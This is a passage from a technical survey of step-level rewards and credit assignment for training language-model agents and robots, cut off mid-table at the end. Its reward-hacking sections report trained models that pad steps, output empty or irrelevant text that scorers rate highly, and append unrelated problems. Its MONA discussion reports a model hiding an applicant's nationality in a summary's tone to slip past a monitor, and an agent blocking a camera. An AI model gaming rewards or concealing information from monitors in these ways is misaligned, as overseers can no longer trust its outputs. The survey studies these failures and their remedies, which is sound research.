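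To keep the error constant in this bound, N has to grow with H³, which is a factor of about 260,000 for 64 turns. The bound may be far too pessimistic, but step labels could still help a lot even if the problem is "not exponentially harder" without them. Also, the process supervision in the theorem consists of the true step rewards, whereas a mathematician who marks the first false step provides knowledge about mathematics that the scores don't contain.

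### Process rewards for agents

Mathematicians can agree on what a false step is, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and is usually estimated from eventual outcomes. When an agent is shopping, for example, opening the page for the wrong product is a mistake if the agent buys it, but sensible research if the agent is comparing two candidates.

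*AgentPRM* (2025) therefore combines two quantities. Promise is the probability that a step leads to the goal, and progress captures how successive steps depend on each other. In the shopping example, opening the wrong product has a promise of 0.25, a loss of 0.5 from the previous step. Both numbers help an agent choose its next action, since a step can have good prospects just because earlier steps were good. The paper reports that the method outperforms others across several tasks, models and ways of sampling, and needs less computing for the same performance. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a different project, also called AgentPRM, in which small models trained with process rewards outperformed agents based on GPT-4o on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Its variant InversePRM learns step rewards from demonstrations, without any outcome reward.

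Estimates based on success are of little use when the agent hardly ever succeeds. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts at several long tasks from a small Qwen model before training. The model failed in 96.5% of the attempts, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no success. An algorithm that compares attempts by outcome learns nothing from such a group. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts did something informative, such as executing a valid command or making measurable progress.

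Their method, TRCA, rewards these actions with a rubric that runs as ordinary code. Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each benchmark, five in each of three categories:

- Evidence rules detect that a step has revealed relevant information, such as an attribute of a product.
- Execution rules detect that a step has accomplished something the task requires, such as selecting the requested option.
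- Invalidity rules detect failed, malformed or pointlessly repeated actions, including premature purchases.

A parser fills in the details of each task, such as the requested colour. The code then applies the rules to what the environment displays before and after each action, using a rule only when there is clear evidence for it. Training doesn't use a language model to judge steps, so scoring each one takes almost no compute. The score means that the step did something recognisably useful, whether or not the agent later succeeded.

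Each step earns two rewards. The foundational reward r^F adds up the rules that the step satisfies, with a minus sign for invalidity. The breakthrough reward r^B counts only evidence and execution rules that no earlier step in the episode has satisfied. The total is

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,r^{F}_t + \lambda\,r^{B}_t$$

with λ = 0.8. If each category has a total weight of 1, each of its rules is worth 0.2. Opening the first product page might satisfy one evidence rule and one execution rule, which makes both rewards 0.4 and the total 0.4. Opening a second product page might satisfy the same two rules, but now only the foundational reward counts, and the total drops to 0.08.

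The breakthrough reward is the change in a measure of how many rules the episode has satisfied so far. This resembles potential shaping, but the potential doesn't return to 0 at the end, so an agent that satisfies every rule and then fails the task keeps the reward. The rubric therefore acts as a second goal alongside success. TRCA adds these rewards to the outcome, sums them from each step to the end of the episode, and compares the sums for steps that different attempts took in similar situations. It then adds the usual comparison of whole attempts.

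These are the average success rates over three runs, in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion | WebShop, 1.5 billion | WebShop, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GraphGPO | 91.7 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 80.3 |
| TRCA | 92.0 | 94.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |

Unlike GRPO, GiGPO also compares steps from similar situations. TRCA does this too but adds a rubric, so the gap between GiGPO and TRCA is the fairest measure of what the rubric contributes. That gap is 11 to 13 points on WebShop and about 4 to 5 on ALFWorld. GraphGPO connects all attempts into a graph of states and credits steps by their relation to successful endings. The difference between GraphGPO and TRCA is small on ALFWorld, and for the smaller model it is well within the spread between runs.

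The rubric helped most early in training. On one type of household task, TRCA reached 69.2% success after 3,840 attempts, while GRPO reached 46.7% after 6,400. Results were worse without the breakthrough reward than without the foundational one, but using the breakthrough reward alone (λ = 1) lowered success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%.

Coded rules suit these benchmarks well because the software reports every selected option and rejected command. Negotiations and kitchens seen through a camera don't provide a comparable record.

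### When the step judge wants something else

The comparison of shopping episodes A and B left the step rewards undetermined. A person who marks opening the wrong product as the first mistake removes much of that uncertainty. A rule that caps the search's reward at 0.2 excludes the reward of 5 that the comparison allowed. The main reason to pay for step judgments is that they add information the comparison doesn't provide.

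Sampled continuations also add information, but only about the environment and the agent's abilities, not about what people want. Someone or something still has to judge how each continuation ended. If a reward model trained on human comparisons does this, its mistakes carry over into the progress rewards. However, exact progress values add up as RUDDER's rewards do, so they cannot rank episodes differently from the score.

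Human marks and rubrics have no such guarantee. TRCA's rules could well give the agent credit for opening the wrong product, because that step opened a candidate and revealed some attributes. Sampling gave the same step −0.5. A customer who wants a careful comparison might prefer the rules' score. But if people preferred episode A because it was quick, the rules would reward the browsing those people disliked. Some faults, such as the office agent's failure to update the schedule, don't belong to any step.

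Judging steps independently of their outcomes can also be an advantage. Uesato and colleagues consider an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, which it could raise by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action on its own merits, the assistant earns no reward for an action's later effect on users' preferences. Progress rewards lack this protection, because an action that makes users easier to please raises the chance of a good rating.

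A mistaken idea of progress is hard to notice when the tests are based on the same idea. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, count this among the most important open measurement problems for agents on long tasks. Comparisons of whole episodes offer a partial check, because the people who made them never saw the rubric. A developer can set aside some of these comparisons and test whether people preferred the episodes with better step scores.

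## Reward hacking at intermediate steps

Developers can check step scores against people's comparisons only on episodes that already exist. Once training starts, the agent tries behaviour that nobody has compared, and its step scores can keep rising while the results get worse.

Reward hacking at intermediate steps has two causes. The formula that turns step scores into credit may reward extra steps, or fewer steps, regardless of what they contain, and the scorer may give high scores to bad steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction, listing biased credit assignment separately from faults such as a preference for long answers. The two causes need different remedies because a better formula doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes, and even a perfect scorer accepts trivial steps because they are correct.

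### Collecting the same reward many times

If a judge gives 0.9 to every step it accepts and the agent receives the sum, a solution in 5 steps earns 4.5, while the same work cut into 20 steps earns 18, even though the judge has made no mistake. The shopping agent exploited a summed reward in much the same way by looping through the search page.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of reward hacking in a small Qwen model trained on competition maths. The model received a reward for a correct final answer, plus the sum of a process reward model's scores for the steps. Its solutions grew much longer, and it became less accurate than a model trained on final answers alone. In one solution, the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, though they only announced what to do ("Establish formula"). Later steps,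 each a single word or an emoji, scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score increased the sum, which reached 146.42.

An obvious fix is to penalise length. When the researchers padded a correct solution with nonsense steps or copies of an intermediate step, however, a reward with a length penalty still favoured the padded version. They proposed two other remedies. One, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

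$$r'_t = \min(r_t - \eta,\; 0)$$

Under Clip with η = 0.9, both solutions in the example above receive 0, while an emoji that scores 0.12 receives −0.78. The other remedy, Delta, uses the differences between neighbouring steps' scores as rewards, so most terms cancel in the sum, as they do in potential shaping. Both remedies stabilised training on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. However, Clip can discourage bad steps but never encourage good ones, and a model that writes nothing gets the highest possible process reward, so the whole incentive to solve the problem has to come from the reward for the final answer.

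### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with a minimum. They call their method PURE, and its process reward model learned from the human labels in PRM800K. One of their examples is a wrong solution with three steps of planning followed by six of calculation:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
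| Step reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Sum from this step on | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Minimum-based return | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Although the step rewards look reasonable, training makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely if each step's credit is the sum of the rewards from that step on. The model in the experiment learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

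If w is the step with the lowest reward in a solution of n steps, PURE gives step t the return

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

In practice, the software uses a smooth version. It multiplies each reward by a weight and then adds up the results as usual:

$$r^*_t = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_t$$

As T approaches 0, all the weight moves to the worst step. The experiments used T = 0.1. With an exact minimum, the solutions with 5 and 20 accepted steps both earn 0.9, so splitting steps does not increase the reward.

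The minimum gives up some of the detail that step rewards were supposed to provide. In the table, the four sound steps at the start receive the same −0.70 as the mistake in step 7, much as they would if the model learned only from the wrong final answer. Even so, training was stable for over 200 steps, and it needed only about 30% as many steps as training on final answers to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. These are the average accuracies on the five benchmarks, using the best saved version of each model:

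| Starting model | Before training | Process rewards only | Final answers only | Process rewards, plus final answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for process rewards with the second model, but the five scores behind that figure average 48.3.)

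Checking a tenth of the answers raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points over process rewards alone. About nine tenths of the largest gain came from a single contest, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%, which makes that gain less impressive. The more important benefit was stability. Every run with process rewards alone eventually started to hack the reward, around step 270 in the run the paper describes. With the checked answers, training stayed about as stable as with final answers alone.

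Cheng and colleagues found three kinds of hacking, and only planning without solving came from summing rewards. Of the other two, which are described below, one came from a faulty baseline and the other from the scorer.

### Averages reward dilution

Averaging step rewards can still leave an agent with an incentive to add steps, because extra correct steps dilute its mistakes. In a solution with one error in 5 steps, the share of correct steps is 4/5, or 0.8. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19, the share rises to 19/20, or 0.95, but the answer is still wrong.

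*ScalePRM* reports this behaviour as "step inflation". In one of its reward formulas, the share of correct steps counted for 40% and the judge's final verdict for 60%. Early in training, the model solved one problem in 19 steps. Later it took 39 steps on the same problem, spreading simple additions over several lines. This formula gave the lowest accuracy of the four tested. The incentive was small, since raising the share of correct steps from 4/5 to 19/20 adds only 0.06 to the reward. But the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards for attempts at the same problem and divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. When all the attempts get the same verdict, the model may have only a difference of 0.06 to learn from.

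Another formula in the same project had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its entire solution into one step. The formula gave each correct step 1/n and each incorrect step −1/n, where n is the number of steps in the solution. A solution with only correct steps therefore adds up to 1, whether it has one step or five. However, before adding up the rewards, the algorithm subtracts the average step reward across all attempts from each one. If most solutions have five correct steps, that average is about 0.2. A correct five-step solution then gets 5 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0, while a correct one-step solution gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

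PURE's second kind of hacking has the same origin. An early version subtracted a baseline, the average step reward of the other solutions, once per step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. The model ended up writing one very long step, which defeats the purpose of judging each step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by spreading the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual length.

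The inflation and reduction in *ScalePRM* both occurred without a penalty on the number of steps. Such a penalty takes little compute, but someone has to decide how many steps a problem should take. The simplest formula doesn't require this decision because it uses only the judge's final verdict. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 41.1%, compared with 44.0% for the best formula, which gives credit only to steps whose mark agrees with the verdict.

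### An editing agent that kept looking

Agents that use tools can pad an episode by repeating actions that are useful the first time. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to edit film trailers. Each task was to select shots, order them, trim them, or add sound and transitions in a final cut. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every turn three times, and training used the average. As in iStar, each turn's advantage was an outcome part plus λ times a process part; here λ was 0.5. The process part compared a turn's score with other attempts' scores at the same turn number.

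Because of that comparison, an extra turn earns nothing on average, so the agent wasn't simply collecting a sum. But each further look at the footage can seem sensible on its own, and a good score for looking doesn't require the agent to finish. After about 30 of the 50 training updates, the process reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before it submitted anything:

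| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Runs that hit a limit | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Process reward that fades out | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

In the last version, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30. The agent kept some of the good habits, such as looking at more frames, and regained most of its ability to finish. It improved most on the final cut, the longest task, where it scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 when trained on outcomes alone. Its average on the other three tasks was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcomes alone. Zhao and colleagues found that the untrained agent's good and bad turns were most evenly mixed in the final cut, which may be why giving all turns equal credit worked worst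 there.

Fading out the process reward requires good timing and an outcome reward that can replace it. The researchers chose the interval after seeing the version without fading fail. A developer who has never seen that failure wouldn't know when to start.

### Scorers that reward the wrong thing

Taking the minimum or average of step scores doesn't help if the scorer gives bad steps high scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained only on a process reward model's scores got above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. The experiment used a small Qwen model, problems from the AIME 2024 maths contest, and two publicly available scorers, neither of which added up step rewards.

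The first, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, and the estimate after the last step served as the solution's reward. During training, this reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. To find out what had improved, Tiwari and colleagues took solutions to problems from the following year's contest and had them reworded without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions scored 0.246 on average. The trained model's scored 0.641, and 0.472 after rewording. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it didn't bring correct answers either.

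The second scorer, from Qwen, looks for the first error, and the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error. This is a warning about PURE's remedy of taking the minimum, which removes the incentive to add steps but also gives full marks to a solution that never starts. Other tests in the paper, which altered solutions or searched for text that raises their scores, also found faulty reasoning that the scorers missed.

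The set-up made hacking unusually likely. AIME problems are so hard for a model of this size that it rarely finds a correct answer to learn from, but it can always change its style. Easier problems, or a reward for correct answers, might have led to less extreme results.

PURE's third kind of hacking was very similar. After enough training on process rewards alone, the model answered maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, and the scorer rated these replies highly. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's design, because it rates each step without access to what follows and so can't detect that the solution has already ended.

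A scorer given the whole solution can also fail. In *ScalePRM*, the model attempted the given problem, then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. The same thing happened with a reward model that judged only whether the final answer was correct, though later in training. Formatting rules stopped it by allowing exactly one answer and nothing after it.

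Coding agents have found similar tricks. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) divides a software-repair episode into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug and testing a fix, and rewards each stage that meets its goals. A language model judges some of those goals. If a goal calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest, an agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test command several times. The method therefore subtracts reward for a list of suspicious actions that ordinary code can detect, such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. With this check, the trained agent almost never repeated commands, and its success rate on the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified was 56.0%. Without it, the agent ran 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model, and its success rate was 49.4%.

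### Keeping the outcome in charge

The check in *Lean4AgenticRL* can only lower a step's reward, so the agent can't earn anything by triggering it. But it catches only the tricks on its list. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem when they doubled the weight of PURE's process rewards. Some long, repetitive solutions passed the program that checks final answers, and training collapsed within five steps of their appearance. The researchers then used a program that detects repetition to give such solutions a reward of zero, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the program missed.

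A more general protection is to keep step rewards too small to outweigh the result. Wang and colleagues give a successful episode an outcome reward of 1 and a failed one −1. The reward for a stage can add or subtract at most 0.5 in a successful episode and 0.2 in a failed one. Leaving aside the penalties, steps in successful episodes earn between 0.5 and 1.5, and steps in failed ones between −1.2 and −0.8, so a step in a failed episode always earns less than one in a successful episode. They also use the stage rewards only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least 75% do, since outcomes are least useful for ranking attempts in those cases. When every attempt fails, however, only the stage rewards distinguish the attempts, so hacking the judge is rewarded again.

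Making the process reward conditional on success closes that gap. Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method listed in Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models, rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes execution. However, a failed attempt then gets no reward for its good steps. For an agent like the one in the *TRCA* experiments, which nearly always failed before training, that would remove most of the reason for having step rewards.

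All of these remedies rely on a trustworthy outcome, and researchers disagree about how much to rely on it. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that judging an agent only on the final state leaves its intermediate steps unconstrained, so it might call a search tool, ignore the results and guess. The editing agent supports the first view, because it finished almost every task when only outcomes counted, but its outcome reward was fairly good. The appended maths problems fooled a judge of final answers, and people who compare whole episodes may be no harder to fool.

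### Approval without credit for later outcomes

When nobody can trust the outcome, a developer can stop later outcomes from affecting the credit for earlier steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, develops this idea. It distinguishes hacking in a single step, such as one flattering reply, from hacking that requires at least two steps. The second kind is harder to catch because each step can look innocent.

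Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the reward that follows. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, instead maximises

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's approval. The approval expresses how useful the overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task, and the overseer gives it without seeing what actually happens. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

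Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the reward and approval for that step, but none to influence later states or rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to influence all of them. Training therefore no longer rewards the agent for preparing a trick that raises its reward later, though the agent may still try to impress the overseer at the current step.

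They tested this in three small environments. Both methods received the same rewards in each, and only the way of passing credit back differed.

In the first, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. A language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

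In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found nothing. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

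The third was a grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents with longer horizons, which took more future steps into account, were more likely to block the camera. The shortest horizon prevented this, but when the approval was noisy, an agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well.

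The approval must not depend on what happens next, which rules out some of the most convenient step rewards. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the episode. The hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision. Math-Shepherd's labels and progress rewards also come from sampled continuations, so they don't provide MONA's protection. Even an overseer who consults a prediction market could end up approving the hack, since traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward.

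MONA prevents the agent from learning any good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good in advance. The paper's example is move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

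In the original grid experiments, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that policy with small models trained on examples to predict whether the agent was heading for the intended result or a hack. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The original agent had done the task 99.9% of the time with ideal approval, and had hacked 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison is unfair to learned approval, because Heath trained for 1,536 steps and the original experiment ran for about a million. The short training also gave the agent little chance to learn to hack.

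### How exposed each method is

The methods in the earlier sections fail in different places:

| Source of step rewards | What an agent can exploit | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of segments | Steps missing from the clips; a constant error that favours long or short episodes | Episodes of fixed length; new comparisons during training |
| Step rewards that add up to the score (additive fits) | Combinations of steps unlike those in the data | An error bound for episodes similar to the data |
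| Changes in a predicted score, without an end correction | Complete episodes whose score the network overestimates | Going in circles earns nothing |
| Changes in a predicted score, with an end correction | Errors in the episode score itself | A theorem that the best policies stay the same |
| A policy's own probabilities (implicit rewards) | Steps that training made more likely by mistake | Updates to the reward model; a separate outcome reward |
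| Direct judgments of steps | Any step that the judge accepts, as often as the agent can produce it | Minimums, caps, penalties and checked outcomes |

Theorems establish only part of the safety ranking. Redistribution with the end correction is safest, because an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards can exploit only the score itself. Among step judges, exact progress is safer than the success rate, as the two-shop example showed. No theorem ranks segment rewards, additive fits and implicit rewards against one another.

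One version of implicit rewards discourages, on average, padding an episode with extra steps. The average of log(π_φ/π_old) over actions drawn from π_old can't be positive, by a standard inequality. In iStar, π_old is the policy that has just acted, so an extra step tends to lower the agent's total reward slightly, whereas an extra accepted step raises it under a judge that gives 0.9. Single steps can still get rewards they don't deserve. If the reference policy is an old model, the inequality no longer covers the current policy's actions, and padding may raise the total reward.

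The theorems for redistribution and MONA also protect against different problems. If people prefer episodes in which an agent has skilfully misled them, redistribution rewards the steps that misled them. MONA removes the incentive to prepare such tricks, but it no longer maximises the score. A developer has to decide whether to trust people's judgement of the finished episode more than their judgement of each step.

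Most of the experimental evidence compares ways of using step judges. Summing step scores did worse than taking their minimum in PURE, the share of correct steps did worse than the verdict alone in *ScalePRM*, and a fixed process reward did worse than a fading one in video editing. For rewards learned from segments, the evidence includes the endless rallies in Pong, the loops that Knox and colleagues found in small grid worlds, and the robots, described in the next section, whose learned rewards picked out the wrong features.

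These experiments can't be used to rank the families of methods, because they use different tasks, models and judges. Cheng and colleagues list a published model trained with PRIME, an implicit method, at 48.9% average accuracy. PURE scored 48.3% with process rewards alone and 53.3% with some checked answers. But other researchers had trained the PRIME model on different data, and accuracy doesn't measure how much undeserved reward a model earned. The video-editing study comes closest to a fair test because it holds the model and tasks constant, but it compares only outcome rewards, a step judge and a method in which the model imitates a better-informed copy of itself.

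No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent with each of the five families of methods on the same human comparisons, then asked people whether they liked the highest-scoring episodes. On present evidence, the riskiest choice is to sum a step judge's scores with no outcome reward, and the safest is to use a corrected redistribution of a trustworthy score. How the other methods rank may depend less on their formulas than on whether people keep comparing new episodes.

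## Evidence from robotics

The 2017 experiments with clips used simulated robots, as have most later studies. Many also replace the human judge with a script that prefers the clip with the higher total of true step rewards. A study with scripted labels can show that a method recovers a known reward, but it provides little evidence about how the method handles human judgment.

### Preference Transformer

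Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, did use human labels, and they dropped two assumptions of the standard formula. One is that a step's reward depends only on the current state and action. The other is that every step counts equally towards the judgment. People watch a clip from beginning to end, so earlier events can change how they see later ones, and striking moments influence them more than the rest. The new formula for the probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ⁰ is

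$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t}{\exp\sum_t w^0_t\,\hat r^0_t + \exp\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t}$$

The reward r̂_t depends on the clip up to step t, while the weight w_t depends on the whole clip. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula reduces to the standard one.

Both quantities come from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It reads the states and actions in order and produces a summary of the clip up to each step. From each summary, a final layer computes the reward r̂_t and two lists of numbers, a query q_t and a key k_t. The better a step's key matches the queries of all H steps in the clip, the higher its weight:

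$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{H} e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The network learns the weights and the rewards together by fitting people's choices, so nobody has to mark the important moments.

For example, suppose a four-legged robot turns towards its goal in one four-step clip and away from it in another. The turns have rewards of 2 and −2, and the other three steps have the same rewards in both clips. If every step has a weight of 0.25, the weighted sums differ by 1 and the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first clip. If the turn has a weight of 0.7 in both clips and the other steps have weights of 0.1 each, the sums differ by 2.8 and the prediction rises to 94%.

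However, the agent never receives the weights during its training. Its reward at each step is r̂_t alone, computed from the most recent 100 steps. If a step has a weight of 0.01, an error of 5 in its reward changes the weighted sum by only 0.05, so training on the comparisons hardly corrects it, but the agent is still trained on the full error. Kim and colleagues mention using the weights in the agent's training as future work.

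They judged the clips themselves, which were three-second videos of simulated robots. Each dataset needed 100 to 1,000 comparisons, which took at most ten minutes for most datasets and one to two hours for the rest. The agents then learned from fixed sets of recorded episodes, without collecting new ones. In the results below, 0 means random movement and 100 means expert performance, except for manipulation, where the numbers are success rates in percent. Each result is an average over four datasets, with eight runs per dataset.

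| Task | True reward | Standard reward model | Reward model with an LSTM memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Lifting and moving objects | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain is large in the mazes, where the robot's heading matters. In manipulation it is about 2 points, less than the usual spread between runs.

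Scripted labels raised the standard model's score for walking and hopping to 79.6 and the LSTM model's to 85.6, while Preference Transformer scored 80.1. Its advantage on those tasks therefore depended on human labels. The script's labels often differed from the human judges'. For instance, when the robot in one clip was closer to the goal but lying on its back, the script's label favored that clip because it was based only on distance. The judges' instructions told them to mark down robots that had fallen or were heading the wrong way, so their labels are evidence about instructed experts more than about people in general.

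The double backflip is the clearest example of why history matters, because the right reward depends on how many times the robot has already turned. With 300 human comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned the backflip from Preference Transformer's rewards, but not from rewards that ignored the past. The evidence for the weights is weaker. In two example clips, they peaked, as hoped, when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. The table doesn't show how much the weights contribute, because Preference Transformer differs from the LSTM model in its network as well as its weights.

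### Borrowing importance from a predictive model

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, look for the important steps in a different place. They suggest that people judge a clip by the moments that best sum it up, and that these are also the most useful moments for predicting what comes next. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, works as follows:

1. A transformer learns to predict the robot's next state from the preceding states and actions. It needs no preference labels for this.
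2. For each clip in the comparisons, the software reads off the attention weight α_t that the transformer gives each step when it predicts the state after the clip.
3. The reward model's current step rewards add up to a predicted score Ĝ for the clip. The software divides this score in proportion to the attention, which gives each step a target of α_tĜ.
4. The reward model trains on the comparisons and the targets together.

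The loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t\hat G\big)^2$$

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons and λ sets the importance of the second. With a predicted score of 2 and attention weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the targets are 0.2, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2.

RUDDER can penalise a bad step in a good episode, but Hindsight PRIOR gives every step in a clip a target of the same sign. If a robot nearly drops a cup in an otherwise good clip, and that step is useful for predicting the rest, the step gets a large positive target that only the human comparisons can correct.

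Hindsight PRIOR was tested on nine simulated tasks, with a script comparing clips throughout training. On the six manipulation tasks, its success rate averaged 0.66 times that of an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, the method it extends, reached 0.56, and the other three competitors did no better. On the three locomotion tasks, Hindsight PRIOR's relative score was 0.59, compared with 0.48 for PEBBLE and 0.55 for the best competitor. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE even when 20% of its own labels were flipped and PEBBLE's were all correct.

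Several ablations suggest that the attention weights matter. Dividing the predicted score equally over the steps did about as well as PEBBLE. Teaching the reward model about the robot's dynamics in another way helped, but less than Hindsight PRIOR did. Exaggerating the differences in attention did not change the results, and neither did using clips four times as long. When λ was so large that the comparisons barely counted, the agent learned nothing. One likely reason is that rewards of zero everywhere satisfy the second term of the loss perfectly.

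However, the scripted judge gave every step the same weight, so the gains can't have come from matching what a judge pays attention to. More likely, the steps that help predict the future in these tasks are also the ones with high true reward. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and leave the comparison with human attention to future work.

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) reduces the need for new labels in another way, by reusing comparisons from a different task. It matches clips from the two tasks so that clips far apart in one task correspond to clips far apart in the other. The label for a new pair is an average of the old labels, weighted by how well the pairs match. On ten pairs of simulated manipulation tasks, with scripted labels on clips of 50 or 100 steps, the transferred labels were right 75% of the time. Agents trained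 on them succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 84% for agents trained on labels made for the new task. The 78% is partly due to a version of Preference Transformer that also estimates how uncertain each reward is. Without it, the success rate was 71%.

The many wrong labels did surprisingly little harm. One explanation is that PEARL's agents, like Preference Transformer's, learned from fixed recordings with an algorithm that keeps them close to recorded behaviour, so they had little opportunity to find situations where the learned reward was badly wrong.

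### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Agents that explore freely do find such situations. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Jeremy Tien and colleagues fitted rewards to scripted comparisons of whole episodes, then let simulated robots practise with those rewards and no further comparisons. The reward models predicted new comparisons very well, but the robots behaved badly:

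| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
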